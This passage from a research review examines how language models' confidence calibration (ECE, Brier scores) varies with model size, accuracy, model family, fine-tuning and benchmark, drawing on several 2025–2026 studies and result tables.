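The small model does better in both adjusted comparisons, a change of winner that Yang and colleagues call a ranking reversal. In another comparison, both models judge the same pool of answers, which contains one from each model. This removes the effect of differences in what the models wrote and shows whether a model favours its own answers.

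The researchers compared a small and a large version of Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). On five sets of questions, they measured stated confidence, agreement among samples, and the probability that a model gave to its answer being true. These pairs supply only 15 of the 40 points in the correlation of −0.67 between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE. The other 25 compare the same model with different amounts of reasoning, so the correlation doesn't reflect size alone.

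Adjusting for accuracy reversed between 0% and 53% of the rankings of small and large models, depending on the kind of confidence, the score and the method of adjustment. Each setting has 15 comparisons, so the highest share is 8 of 15, about what we would expect if the ordinary ranking were unrelated to the ranking at equal accuracy. Averaged over all kinds of confidence and adjustments, 35% of the rankings reversed on knowledge questions and 37% on reasoning questions. Most rankings therefore stayed the same, although the larger models' advantage often shrank.

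A reversal doesn't prove that the larger model is worse at judging its own answers. Suppose a large model is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence, while a small model is right 50% of the time and always states 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated. If the large model's answers are reweighted to 50% accuracy, its confidence stays at 80% and its ECE rises to 0.30. The small model's ECE is still zero, so it appears better calibrated. Matching can favour the large model instead. If both models are 75% accurate on the matched questions, the large model is off by 0.05 and the small one by 0.25. In the experiments, which included the comparisons of reasoning, the two adjustments agreed in 79% of cases on whether a ranking had reversed, but no adjustment measures only how well a model judges its own answers.

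The ordinary ECE still matters to users. If a larger model is right more often than a smaller one when both state 90% confidence, users can rely on its figure more, whatever the reason. But an advantage that comes from accuracy may disappear on harder questions. Qwen2.5-14B had a calibration error of 0.023 on ARC-Challenge and 0.129 on TruthfulQA, so its good calibration on ARC-Challenge was not a general property of the model.

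### Results that don't follow size

On ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the larger model of each generation had the better Brier score. Claude Opus models scored better than the Sonnet models released alongside them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 against 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers did not control for accuracy, and higher accuracy also improves the Brier score. A human volunteer scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 70.5% accuracy against the model's 82.7%. The volunteer's confidence must therefore have contributed more to the score.

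More reasoning did not improve the score steadily either. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but scored 0.121 at high effort. The small difference between the standard and high settings could be due to chance.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled in missing parts of mathematical proofs, and the more accurate models were again not always better calibrated. Gemini 3 was the second most accurate, but its ECE of 0.27 was more than twice that of GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 was right only 41% of the time but was much better calibrated than Gemini 3, with an error of at most 0.22 in any confidence bin. Its mean confidence was therefore at most 63%, well below the 80–100% typical of the small models on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, so some large models do lower their stated confidence on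 a hard task.

Model family can matter more for calibration than size. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) measured confidence from the entropy of token probabilities in five Qwen and Llama models. Average ECE was 0.275 for Qwen and 0.565 for Llama, while the correlation between parameter count and ECE was only −0.25. Five models are too few to estimate the effect of size well.

In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026), the larger of two Ministral 3 models was clearly worse calibrated. The models predicted whether readers of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, based on 3 to 72 of each reader's earlier reactions. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to the reaction it predicted.

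| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 49.1% | 66% | 0.165 |
| 8B | 53.6% | 74% | 0.200 |
| 3B, fine-tuned on the task | 70.9% | 70% | 0.009 |
| 8B, fine-tuned on the task | 75.8% | 75% | 0.006 |

Accuracy and confidence both rose with size, but confidence rose faster. They moved in opposite directions only when the models were given more of a reader's history. For every ten additional reactions, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by about 2.5 points and its confidence fell by about 0.9. Since the model was overconfident, both changes would narrow the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Fine-tuning on the task nearly eliminated the calibration error at both sizes, so here the training data mattered much more than the number of parameters.

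Models can also reach the same accuracy in different ways. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares models weakened by several methods, including smaller size, damaged memory, shortened reasoning and quantization, which stores parameters with less precision. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in overconfidence. Partial or outdated memory led to much more overconfidence than complete ignorance or answering from supplied evidence. For instance, a model that learned the name of a company's former director may confidently give that name, whereas a model that never learned any name has less basis for a confident answer.

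This finding limits both the accuracy explanation and the comparison at equal accuracy, because two equally accurate models may fail for different reasons. The finding may also help explain why the same model is calibrated on one task and overconfident on another, since the model could lack the relevant knowledge on the first and have outdated knowledge on the second.

### Whether confidence becomes more task-specific with size

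Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether confidence becomes more specific to each benchmark as models grow beyond 7 billion parameters. The studies of size described here compare finished models from the same family and don't vary the data mixture at each size, so their results are also hard to relate to the change that Fan and colleagues found between 240 million and 1 billion parameters.

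The results for ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA allow a rough test for stated confidence. The table shows the gap between the two benchmarks for the smallest and largest models of two families.

| Model | Accuracy: ARC-Challenge minus TruthfulQA | ECE: TruthfulQA minus ARC-Challenge | Implied confidence: ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 2 points | −0.01 | 0.81, 0.79 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 25 points | 0.24 | 0.92, 0.91 |
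| Gemma3-1B | 2 points | −0.01 | 0.94, 0.91 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22 points | 0.19 | 0.96, 0.93 |

In both families, calibration became much more task-specific as models got larger, but stated confidence did not. The smallest models did badly on both benchmarks and were about equally overconfident on them. The larger models improved more on ARC-Challenge but stated nearly the same confidence on both benchmarks, so the gap in calibration error (ECE) between the benchmarks grew by about as much as the gap in accuracy. In Qwen2.5, neither gap grew steadily with size.

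Kobalczyk and van der Schaar looked for a similar change in the answer probabilities of pretrained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In several model families, calibration varied more between questions in the larger models. They suggest that accuracy may improve unevenly across subjects as models grow. Their search for miscalibrated regions can find patterns in noise, so they repeated it after shuffling the correct answers in the data used to find the regions. This check has results at two sizes for two families, all from the task of judging which of two responses people preferred.

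| Model | Spread of local errors | Spread after shuffling | Extra ECE in the worse region | Extra ECE after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 3B | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| Ministral 3, 14B | 0.173 | 0.052 | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.154 | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.199 | 0.174 | 0.135 | 0.063 |

For Qwen3, the spread after shuffling grew more with size than the real spread did, so noise could explain the increase. The extra error in the worse region is stronger evidence because the researchers measured it on new questions. It grew with size in both families, and in Ministral 3 the search found no extra error after shuffling. Larger models therefore seem less evenly calibrated on this task, but the comparison covers only one dataset and doesn't show how calibration differs between benchmarks.

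The effect of model size can depend on the type of text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares how uncertain models are while generating text with how well they predict real text. The two should match, but the models became too uncertain as they wrote more. This mismatch was smaller for larger models on code, but about the same across model sizes on ordinary text.
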